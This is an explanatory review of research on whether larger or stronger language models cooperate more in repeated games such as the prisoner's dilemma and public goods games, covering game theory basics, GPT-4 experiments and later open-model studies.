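# Does scale change how language models cooperate in repeated games? GPT-4, smaller models and later evidence

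## Repeated games, and four things that "scale" can mean

In a repeated game, the same players play several rounds, and after each round they learn what the other did. Economists and biologists use such games to study cooperation, because repetition lets players reward or punish earlier behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have also had these games played by large language models, which are programs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text. Some of these researchers ask whether bigger or stronger models cooperate more than small ones. Interpreting their results requires knowing what the games reward, how people play them, and what "bigger or stronger" means in each experiment.

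### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff at the other's expense, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Four payoffs define the game: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating alone. The standard values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which serve as the running example here. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) both use them.

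| Points for the row player | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So in a single round both players defect. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. But both players would earn 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated, so mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse.

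Game theorists often also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs narrowly meet that requirement (6 against 5).

### When the players know the last round

Suppose the experimenter announces ten rounds, which gives the game a known horizon. In round 10, neither player can be punished later for defecting, so the round is a single prisoner's dilemma and both defect. Both players can work this out beforehand, so they know that nothing they do in round 9 will change round 10. Round 9 is then a single game too, and both defect again. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Reasoning from the last round to the first to find the best play now is called backward induction.

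*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) states that always defecting is the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium strategy. A strategy is "subgame-perfect" if it remains a best reply from any point the game might reach, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out. Over ten rounds, two players who always defect earn 10 points each, while two who always cooperate earn 30 each.

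The argument for defecting is weaker in the early rounds than in the last. Pal and colleagues point out that defecting in the final round scores more points regardless of what a player believes about the opponent. Of the five models they tested, only GPT-5 defected in that round. Defecting in round 1 scores more only if the player is right to expect the opponent to reason the same way. A grim-trigger opponent, for example, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. Against that opponent, always defecting scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the next nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth scores 32.

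Cooperation breaks down because each player tries to defect first. If the opponent plans to defect from round 10, a player earns more by defecting from round 9 (30 points) than by waiting until round 10 (28 points), and an opponent who foresees that will start in round 8. Embrey and colleagues treat this step as the building block of backward induction. They also cite a 1982 argument by Kreps and three co-authors that cooperating for a while can be an equilibrium, even with a known end, if a player is unsure what type of opponent it faces. So a player that cooperates early in a ten-round game has not necessarily failed to think ahead.

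### When the game may go on

Now let the game continue after each round with probability δ, so that nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who cooperates throughout earns R in every round that takes place, and the expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once earns T in that round and P in every round after it, because the opponent never cooperates again:

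T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the running payoffs this is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If the game is more likely than not to continue, two grim-trigger players have no reason to deviate. At δ = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals against grim trigger are 30 points for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. A game of exactly ten rounds gives the same totals, but cooperation is now an equilibrium because neither player knows which round is the last, when defecting would be safe.

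The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Always defecting is still an equilibrium at any δ, since a player gains nothing by cooperating alone with a defector. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also consider a stricter test, risk dominance, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), a survey of laboratory experiments with people. Grim trigger passes this test if it is still the better choice for a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. The test also takes into account the loss from cooperating alone, and with the running payoffs their formula gives a threshold of δ = 0.6.

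Grim trigger is the harshest way to enforce cooperation. Tit-for-tat is milder. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. The two strategies produce the same moves until somebody defects. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident. The other copies the defection while the first returns to cooperating, and they keep swapping roles, so each earns 5 and 0 points in turn, an average of 2.5 a round. After the same accident, two grim-trigger players each earn 1 point a round from then on.

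Getting back to 3 takes forgiveness, which means cooperating again after the other player has defected. A player can forgive at once or after a period of punishment. In tests by Pal and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.3 cooperated in 13 of 50 trials immediately after the other player had exploited it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 always defected in that situation, but always cooperated again after a round of mutual defection.

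Cooperation is usually measured by the cooperation rate, the share of a player's decisions that are cooperative. This differs from the player's score. A player that defects in every round of a ten-round game against an unconditional cooperator has a cooperation rate of zero and the highest possible score.

### The same problem in a group

The public goods game extends the dilemma to more than two players. Each member of a group can contribute to a common pool, the experimenter multiplies the contributions and shares the result equally, and each member gains by letting the others contribute. In the version Bin Tareaf uses, four players each receive 20 points per round, and every point in the pool returns 0.4 points to each player.

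If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 points and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps the 20 while the other three contribute everything ends with 44, and a player who contributes everything alone ends with 8. The payoffs 44, 32, 20 and 8 correspond to T, R, P and S. A player always loses 0.6 points on each point contributed, so over a known number of rounds backward induction leads to zero contributions, just as it leads to defection in the two-player game.

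### How people play

People do not fully follow backward induction. Embrey and colleagues had undergraduates at New York University play for money over 20 or 30 successive games with a known number of rounds, changing partners between games. One of their payoff sets has the same relative gain from defecting as the running example, but a larger loss from being exploited. In eight-round games with those payoffs, students cooperated in 80% of first rounds during their first fifteen games and in 88% afterwards. Cooperation in the last round fell from 9% to 3%, and cooperation over all rounds fell from 60% to 55%. Shortening the game to four rounds roughly halved the overall rate, to 28% in the first fifteen games and 21% afterwards.

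Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on games with an uncertain end, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In participants' first game, 51% cooperated in round 1 where the payoffs and δ made cooperation an equilibrium, and 34% where they did not. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. People seem to learn when cooperation cannot last, but even where it can, about half open by defecting. The effect of δ also grows with practice. For payoffs somewhat more favorable to cooperation than those in the running example, the survey's estimates of first-round cooperation rise from 49% at δ = 0.105 to 62% at δ = 0.895 in a first game, and from 20% to 81% in a fifteenth.

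Language models usually play each game in a fresh prompt, with no earlier games to learn from, so the figures for inexperienced players look like the closer match. However, a model's training data may have included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma.

Bin Tareaf uses a single human range for the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperation rate of 0.20 to 0.50, and credits it to Mengel (2018), *Risk and Temptation*, an analysis of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. The range is useful, but the students in the eight-round games cooperated more, so it is not a limit on what people do. Mengel found that an index of temptation best explains differences in cooperation between finitely repeated games, so a human baseline is informative only to the extent that its payoffs match those in the model's game. For public goods games, Bin Tareaf's human benchmark is a contribution of about half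 the endowment in round 1 and 15% in round 10.

### How a language model plays

A language model continues the text it is given, called the prompt, and has no record of earlier rounds unless the prompt includes one. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues gave each of the two players its own prompt, which turned the payoff table into a few sentences of rules, added the history of the game so far, and ended by asking which option the player chooses. Once both had answered, the researchers added the moves and scores to both histories and sent the longer prompts for the next round. Each game lasted ten rounds.

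The researchers designed the setup to keep out other influences. They gave the options the neutral labels F and J, since words like "cooperate" might prompt a model to behave well for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero and accepted only a one-token answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the models could not write out any reasoning. Under these conditions, GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that had defected once.

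In their main experiments, Pal and colleagues asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, instead of having it play through a game. They repeated each question 50 times. The answers give five cooperation probabilities, from which one can calculate how the model would fare against any opponent. This method can't capture responses to events more than one round old, though the researchers also ran a version with two rounds of memory.

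In both designs, the model learns the horizon from the wording of the prompt. In one of their experiments, Pal and colleagues replaced "several rounds" with a sentence giving the probability that the interaction ends after each round, which is 1 − δ. Unlike a person in a laboratory, who sees games stop, a model answering one isolated question has only that sentence as evidence of the horizon, and if it ignores the sentence, it will behave the same at every δ.

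### What "scale" refers to

In its plainest sense, scale means model size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts during training. Researchers can know a model's size only if its developer publishes it, as developers usually do for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bin Tareaf tested twelve of these, including Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Such a series comes close to a test of size because the models share a developer and a release. The comparison is still imperfect because Bin Tareaf ran four of the twelve models in compressed form to fit them on one consumer graphics card.

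For closed models, the nearest substitute is the model tier, which is a model's place in its developer's range from cheap and small to expensive and strong. "Sonnet" in Claude Sonnet 4 and "Pro" in Gemini 2.5 Pro are tier names. Anyone can find a model's tier on a price list. Tiers rank models within one company's range, but they don't give the ratio between the models' sizes, and there is no reason to think that one company's middle tier matches another's.

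Scale can also mean the model generation, the release series to which a model belongs, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5. A model's generation is always visible, but its effect is hard to interpret because a new generation usually brings new training data and methods along with any change in size. Open models allow a partial check. Bin Tareaf's list includes Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 8 billion, so readers can compare generations at nearly the same size.

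Finally, a reasoning model is one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers generally announce this training, which need not add parameters. The Qwen3 models have an optional reasoning mode, so the same model can play a game with the mode on or off. Bin Tareaf switched it off throughout, which left one reasoning-trained model among the twelve, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. Closed models often gain reasoning training along with other changes. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in both generation and reasoning training, so either could explain a difference in how the two cooperate.

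The same difficulty affects the experiment that started this line of work. Akata and colleagues compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described GPT-4 as the largest language model of its time, and reported that larger models generally outperformed smaller ones. But OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count, so the experiment compares models by generation and general capability. If GPT-4 defects more than GPT-3, the cause could be its size, its training text, or the later training that made it an assistant.

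## What the GPT-4 experiments found

Akata and colleagues' 2023 preprint compared OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in May 2025 compared five models: GPT-4, OpenAI's older text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. It also added games against people. All five models are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current models.

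The researchers also tried six smaller open models, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, including the 7- and 13-billion versions of Llama 2. More than 95% of the time, these models picked whichever option the prompt listed first, so the researchers left them out. This is the study's most direct evidence about model size, because the three versions of Llama 2 share a developer and a release. But it only shows whether a model can play the game at all, not whether it cooperates.

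### Scores in 144 games

Akata and colleagues used 144 games for two players with two options each, and the prisoner's dilemma was only a small part of the experiment. They sorted the games into six families. In win–win games, one outcome is best for both players. In biased games, both players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. In unfair games, one player can always win by playing properly. Cyclic games have no stable outcome. In second-best games, both players do better if they settle together for the second-best payoff. The sixth family contains the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Each model played every model, including itself, in both player positions. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number from the start.

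The researchers measured performance with a normalised score, which is the points a model won divided by the most it could have won if the other player's moves had suited it in every round. These are the scores for three of the families and for all games together.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma family | Biased games | Win–win games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.992 | 0.854 |
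| text-davinci-003 | 0.841 | 0.761 | 0.972 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.838 | 0.794 | 0.878 | 0.814 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.988 | 0.730 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.731 | 0.632 | 0.915 | 0.697 |

GPT-4 came first in all six families. Its lead over each of the other models is statistically clear, but some of the margins are narrow: 0.015 over text-davinci-003 across all games, and 0.030 in the prisoner's dilemma family. That family is also small. Akata and colleagues count 63 prisoner's dilemma games out of 1,224, which works out at seven payoff tables, each played in the nine pairings that three models allow. (The count seems to date from the preprint, since five models allow 25 pairings.)

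### GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma

Akata and colleagues then examined one prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Besides the five models, they used three fixed strategies as partners. One always cooperated and one always defected. The third defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds, which tested whether a model would start cooperating again.

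GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, but its partner defected, and GPT-4 then defected in all nine remaining rounds. It never defected against partners that always cooperated, including a copy of itself. This is how a grim-trigger player behaves, cooperating until its partner defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Against text-davinci-003, which defected in two of the ten rounds, GPT-4 defected in eight and won by 83 points to 23.

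Akata and colleagues attribute GPT-4's strength in these games to its tendency to defect most of the time, especially after the other player has defected once. The published move counts only partly support this. Averaged over all eight partners, GPT-4 defected in 41% of rounds, slightly less than text-davinci-003 (46%) and far less than Claude 2 (88%). Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected. GPT-4 also didn't score highest in this game. It averaged 73 points a game, behind Claude 2 (79) and the strategy of always defecting (80). The other seven players averaged 61 overall, which is presumably what the researchers mean when they report that GPT-4 generally played better than the rest.

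Claude 2 got ahead by exploiting players that never retaliated. Against the player that always cooperates, Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 each defected in nine of the ten rounds and earned 98 points, while GPT-4 cooperated throughout and earned 80. Refusing to forgive defections helped GPT-4 only when the other player had defected first.

### What changed GPT-4's behaviour

To check whether the result depended on one prompt, the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the unit of payment (points, dollars or coins). They also added cover stories and explicit goals, lengthened the games, and described the payoffs in words. They concluded that no single feature of the prompt explained why GPT-4 rarely resumed cooperating after its partner defected. In the tests that varied labels and units, mutual cooperation with the partner that defected once stayed at or below 10% of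 rounds, except in two combinations that used coins.

GPT-4 may have failed to notice that its partner wanted to cooperate again. To test this, the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, including the first. This is the best possible play against such a partner, because GPT-4's choices can't change the partner's moves.

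GPT-4 began to cooperate again after the other player defected when Akata and colleagues told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. According to their preprint, it did so in round 3, after retaliating once. Experiments by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had found that people also forgive more readily when they know this.

The sentence about mistakes did not change the payoffs or the number of rounds, and GPT-4 would still have earned more against this partner by defecting. It therefore scored lower when it forgave the partner than when it did not.

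### What the normalised score rewards

We can calculate that loss for the partner that defects once and then cooperates for nine rounds. The calculation uses the payoffs from the previous section (5, 3, 1 and 0), which differ from the ones Akata and colleagues used.

A player that never forgives earns 0 points in round 1 and 5 in each of the next nine rounds, totalling 45. The most one player could earn in ten rounds is 50, so the normalised score is 0.90. The partner earns 5 points in round 1 and none afterwards, so the joint total is 50.

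A player that forgives from round 3 earns 0 in the first round, 5 in the second and 3 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 29 points and a normalised score of 0.58. The partner also earns 29, so the joint total is 58. Forgiving raises the pair's total but cuts the forgiver's own score by more than a third.

The same pattern appears in the points from the actual experiment, where mutual cooperation is worth more. Here are the results against the partner that defected once.

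| Model | Own points | Partner's points | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Claude 2 | 88 | 18 | 106 |
| text-davinci-003 | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| text-davinci-002 and Llama 2 (each) | 72 | 82 | 154 |

The models' ranking by their own points is the reverse of their ranking by joint points. Text-davinci-003, which is in the middle of both rankings, played the forgiving sequence from the example without any hint about mistakes.

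With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players can earn at most 6 points between them in a round, so their normalised scores can add up to at most 1.2. Steady cooperation gives each player 0.6, and if one player scores above that, the other must score below it. A player who scores above the level of steady cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma has therefore exploited somebody.

Whether GPT-4's refusal to forgive counts as good play also depends on the partner the researchers chose, which in this test never retaliates. If the partner instead defected in round 1 and then copied the other player's last move, never forgiving would earn 13 points with the same payoffs, because both players would defect from round 3 onward. Forgiving from round 3 would earn 0 points in that round but then restore cooperation, for a total of 26 points.

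### Battle of the Sexes

In biased games, GPT-4's inflexibility lowered its own score. Akata and colleagues studied the best-known of these games, the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the football lover gets 10 points and the ballet lover gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs swap. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns.

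The researchers therefore paired GPT-4 with a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its own favorite in all ten rounds, so they matched only half the time. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35, whereas taking turns would have given each of them 85.

GPT-4 could predict its alternating partner's moves but did not use those predictions when choosing its own. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5. When they showed it the same game as an outside observer, it was correct from round 3. They then had it predict the other player's move before choosing, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this method, GPT-4 took turns from round 5 (round 6 in the preprint), and the share of matching choices against the alternating partner rose from 50% to 80%. When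 both players were copies of GPT-4, the share rose from 60% to 100%.

The one-token limit on answers therefore caused part of what looked like stubbornness. This affects comparisons with newer models, many of which write out their reasoning by default.

### Games against people

The published version tests the same prompt with 195 human participants. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes. The researchers told them they might face a person or a program, but everyone played GPT-4, with either the ordinary prompt or the one that asks for a prediction first.

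In the Battle of the Sexes, participants scored higher against the version of GPT-4 that predicted their move before choosing its own (regression coefficient 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two players chose the same option more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly (coefficient 0.24, P = 0.01), while participants' scores hardly changed (0.10, P = 0.64). Participants were also more likely to think this version was human.

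These trials show that changing GPT-4's prompt also has an effect when it plays with people, at least in games where the players need to coordinate. They can't show whether GPT-4 is more or less cooperative than a person, because no participant played another human. The researchers also didn't test the sentence about mistakes, which had made GPT-4 forgive, in games with people.

### Why GPT-4 can look generous

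Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, report that the models they tested, including GPT-4, cooperate more than people do. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, contrast this result with the unforgiving play that Akata and colleagues found.

The two findings need not conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma of Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 opened with cooperation and continued for as long as the other player did. Its cooperation rate is therefore 100% against a partner that never defects, but 10% against one that defects only in round 1, because GPT-4 never cooperates again. GPT-4 will look generous in a study that mainly measures first moves or uses friendly partners, and unforgiving in one where the partner defects early. Its first moves also look generous compared with people's, since at most about half of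 the beginners in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey opened by cooperating.

The wording of the situation also has an effect. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four different games, each set in five social contexts: a summit of heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, talks on environmental commitments, a conversation between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. They ran every combination 300 times. Each game lasted one round, so the results concern opening moves and not forgiveness.

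In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 mostly defected in four of the five contexts but always cooperated between friends. In their preprint, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari measured how much each game and each context contributed to GPT-4's choices. The friends context contributed 0.161, about as much as any of the games (0.142 to 0.186), while no other context contributed more than 0.032. They also asked GPT-4 to explain one of its decisions to cooperate with a friend. Its explanation was that a one-time choice sends a single, significant signal about trust and leaves no later chance to adjust. In standard theory, having no later rounds is a reason to defect. This is only one explanation, though, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

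GPT-4 usually defected in Lorè and Heydari's one-move game but cooperated on its first move in Akata and colleagues' ten-round game. One obvious reason is that the second game had nine more rounds to come. The payoffs also differed. Defecting against a cooperator doubled a player's points from 5 to 10 in Lorè and Heydari's game, but raised them by a quarter, from 8 to 10, in Akata and colleagues' game. Lorè and Heydari also assigned the model a role, such as a chief executive, and used a temperature of 0.8 instead of zero. Nobody can tell from these two studies which of these differences mattered most.

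Two of the teams tested the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 against an opponent that defected in every round, and their different results are more direct evidence that design matters. In the games of Akata and colleagues, Llama 2 cooperated ten times out of ten. In those of Fontana and colleagues, it switched to steady defection after roughly five to ten rounds. The prompt used by Fontana and colleagues called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", announced 100 rounds, told the model to aim for as many points as possible in the long run, and asked for a reason with each answer. The amount of history in the prompt also changed the outcome. When Llama 2 saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. When it saw the whole game, it gradually returned to cooperating and was doing so fully after round 50.

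### Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 over 100 rounds

The main experiment by Fontana and colleagues did not include GPT-4, but it helps separate the effect of size from other causes. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and repeated each game 100 times. The opponents cooperated at random, with a probability that was fixed within each game but varied between games. The researchers also asked the models about the rules and history of the game to check that they could follow it. Their accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%.

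A random opponent does not respond to what the other player does, so always defecting earns the most. If the opponent cooperates 70% of the time, defecting earns 3.8 points a round on average and cooperating earns 2.1. Llama 3 came closest to this strategy. It cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds against every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds against one that never did. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but its cooperation rose sharply as the opponent's rate went from 60% to 70%. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually, and it still defected in some rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

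Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more cooperative than people, and that Llama 3 plays more like people do. This comparison is only approximate, because the human data come from earlier experiments in which people played one another, while the models played random opponents over 100 announced rounds. The comparison between the two Llama models is more reliable, because both faced the same opponents with the same prompt. Both also have 70 billion parameters, so size cannot explain why Llama 3 was much less forgiving than Llama 2.

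### GPT-4 against the smaller models

These studies support the claim that GPT-4 earned modestly more points in short games than the older and smaller models. GPT-4 also responded more to the payoffs. Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-3.5 often defected even in a game where cooperating is better for both players, while GPT-4 always cooperated in that game. However, GPT-4 treated their four games as only two types. Llama 2, which scored lowest in Akata and colleagues' experiment, distinguished between the four more finely.

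It is much less clear whether GPT-4 was more or less cooperative than smaller models. In the prisoner's dilemma of Akata and colleagues, it cooperated in 59% of rounds, compared with 12% for Claude 2 and 100% for Llama 2. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round whatever their partner did, and they also chose football in every round of the Battle of the Sexes. In the prompts that the researchers printed, the letter J stood for cooperating in the first game and for football in the second. The two models may simply have answered J every time, a habit similar to the one that disqualified the six smaller models. If so, their perfect cooperation rates don't show how they treat a partner.

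GPT-4's higher score does not show that it planned ahead. A model could play the same way just by checking whether the other player had ever defected, and several of GPT-4's moves suggest that it did not consider later rounds. When it played a copy of itself, it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points. Defecting in round 10, when the other player could no longer respond, would have earned it 82. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. They suggest that it may lack any mechanism for backward induction.

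## The view that larger models cooperate more

GPT-4's size is unknown, but open-weight models allow a direct test of whether larger models cooperate more. The best evidence that they do comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), which tested 41 models, all open-weight, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in six group games.

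### Six games for ten players

In the standard setup, ten players form two groups of five. The researchers ran each game 50 times per model, usually for three rounds.

In the Common-Pool Resource game, players share a pool of 100 tokens and each can take up to 10. The experimenter triples whatever is left and divides it equally, so a token left in the pool earns the players 3 points in total but the one who left it only 0.3. A second version lets players pay to punish members of their own group who took too much. In the Public Goods game, each player can keep 10 tokens, put them in the group's pool, which doubles them, or put them in a pool for all ten players, which multiplies them by 1.5.

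The other three games have a different structure. In Collective Risk, the players must together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings. In Weakest-Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. In O-Ring, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, players pay to draw resources from a shared pool for a joint task, which fails if anyone draws too little.

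The rules imply the following points per player. The last column assumes that everyone else sticks to the best joint plan.

| Game | Everyone follows the best joint plan | Everyone plays selfishly | The most one player can get by departing from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-Pool Resource | 30 | 10 | 37 |
| Public Goods | 20 | 10 | 26 |
| Collective Risk | 90 | 50 on average | 89 |
| Weakest-Link | 10 | 0 | 9 |
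| O-Ring | 14 | 0 | 13 |

Kumar and colleagues placed every result on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the Pareto optimum and 1 is the selfish Nash equilibrium. They then fitted a regression to 89,475 simulations to estimate how far each factor moves a result along the scale when the others stay the same. The factors include model size, the game, prompt style, model family and the model's score on a mathematics test.

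Larger models came closer to the optimum. Each tenfold increase in size changed the result by −0.058 (95% interval −0.099 to −0.016). The finding also held in a separate regression that used only two plain versions of the prompt, where the size coefficient was −0.064 and the choice of wording made no clear difference.

The paper gives two sets of figures for the main regression. The −0.058 comes from the full table in the appendix, which covers all 41 models. The main text gives −0.051, based on 35 models and 87,475 simulations, with a much narrower interval of −0.053 to −0.050. The two estimates are close, but the appendix's wider interval is more believable because each model has the same size in all its simulations. The comparison therefore rests on a few dozen models, however many games each one plays.

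### How much difference size makes

The models range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, a 117-fold increase, or 2.07 tenfold steps. At 0.058 per tenfold step, the predicted shift across the entire range is 0.12, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.20.

In the Common-Pool Resource game, the scale runs from taking nothing to taking all 10 tokens, so a shift of 0.12 means that each player takes 1.2 fewer tokens. If all ten players do this, each gains 2.4 points of the 20 possible from full cooperation.

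The choice of game matters much more than model size. Results in Weakest-Link were 0.52 closer to the optimum than results in Collective Risk, more than four times the shift from the smallest model to the largest. Results also vary a great deal in ways the regression doesn't explain, with a standard deviation of 0.222. If this unexplained variation is roughly bell-shaped, one simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model would come closer to the optimum than one of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family, in the same game, about 65% of the time. If size made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

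Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor of how collaborative a model is. This is fair if size is compared with the prompting methods they tried. Asking models to write out their reasoning had no clear effect. Theory-of-mind prompting, which asks models to consider what the other players are thinking, changed results by −0.035, an effect about as large as that of making the model four times larger.

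Their "thinking" variants, which are reasoning models, did not clearly differ from the others in the full table (0.021, interval −0.067 to 0.110). The main text reports them as slightly less cooperative, but with the same kind of implausibly narrow interval. The researchers relate this lower cooperation to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which found that reasoning models contribute less in public goods games.

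### Restraint or coordination

A sceptic could object that some of these games don't require any sacrifice. In Weakest-Link, a player who expects everyone else to choose 10 should also choose 10. The table above shows that in O-Ring and Collective Risk, too, nobody gains by departing from the best joint plan once the others follow it. Doing well in these three games takes trust and coordination. Only the Common-Pool Resource and Public Goods games resemble the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by exploiting others who cooperate.

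The models did best where there was no such temptation. In Weakest-Link, 64% of results were near the optimum, compared with 17% in Collective Risk, 3% in the common-pool game with punishment and less than 1% in the same game without punishment. A model's average over the six games is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a prisoner's dilemma.

However, coordination games don't seem to be where the larger models gained their advantage. Kumar and colleagues single out several models at each end of the range:

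| Average choice, from 0 to 10 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 (14B) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in Weakest-Link | 9.9–10.0 | 6.1–9.5 | 10 |
| Tokens taken in Common-Pool Resource | 9.5–10.0 | 4.1–5.3 | 0 |
| Contribution per round in Collective Risk | 8.7–9.8 | 1.0–2.1 | about 1 |

The small models coordinated better in Weakest-Link, while the larger ones took about half as much from the common pool as the small ones did, and taking less there is a sacrifice. This answers the objection, at least for these models.

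But the table also suggests that the larger models may have understood the games better rather than been more cooperative. The small models chose a number close to 10 in all three games. That is the most cooperative choice in the first game and the most selfish in the second. In the third it is needlessly generous, since the group needs only about a tenth of what they gave. Kumar and colleagues write that these models fail to tell the games apart and default to extremes. Akata and colleagues left out small models with a similar problem, because they nearly always picked the first option. A model that answers 10 in every game isn't selfish, and a larger model that takes 5 tokens in the second may only have understood the question.

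The regression doesn't show how much of the size effect comes from this habit, because it estimates one size coefficient for all six games. It also measures distance from the optimum, so giving far too much in Collective Risk presumably counts against a model much as giving nothing does. A regression with a separate size effect for each game, limited to models that clearly respond to the rules, would be a better test.

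The setup has smaller problems too. The printed prompt for the Public Goods game gives the group size as eight, when it is five. The researchers also put the fair contribution in Collective Risk at 1.25 tokens per round, which is correct for eight players but should be 1 for ten. Neither error removes the dilemma, but both make the distances from the optimum less exact.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether behaviour in the games carries over to work by having teams of agents share a budget while analysing a dataset and writing a scientific report. With game behaviour and test scores held constant, larger models wrote more complete and higher-quality reports, though not more accurate ones. Models that took more from the common pool wrote less accurate reports, but their reports scored higher for quality, so restraint in the games did not predict better reports on every measure.

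### A round-robin between 100 models

The claim about size also has some informal support from the prisoner's dilemma. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a tournament in which more than 100 models played a total of about 10,000 repeated games against one another. Within a series of models, the smaller versions tended to defect more, and this tendency consistently disappeared in the larger versions.

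A round-robin gives every model roughly the same opponents. But 100 models form 4,950 pairs, so each pair met only about twice, and each model played around 200 games. The post describes the pattern but gives no coefficient for model size or margin of error, so readers can't compare the effect with the one Kumar and colleagues found.

The players could also send each other messages. GLM-4.5 reached the top 15 while mostly cooperating, often by persuading its opponent to cooperate too. Llama 3.1 8B almost always defected, even though its messages suggested it would cooperate. If larger models are better at reaching agreements, they could defect less in this tournament without being more inclined to cooperate with an opponent that sent no messages.

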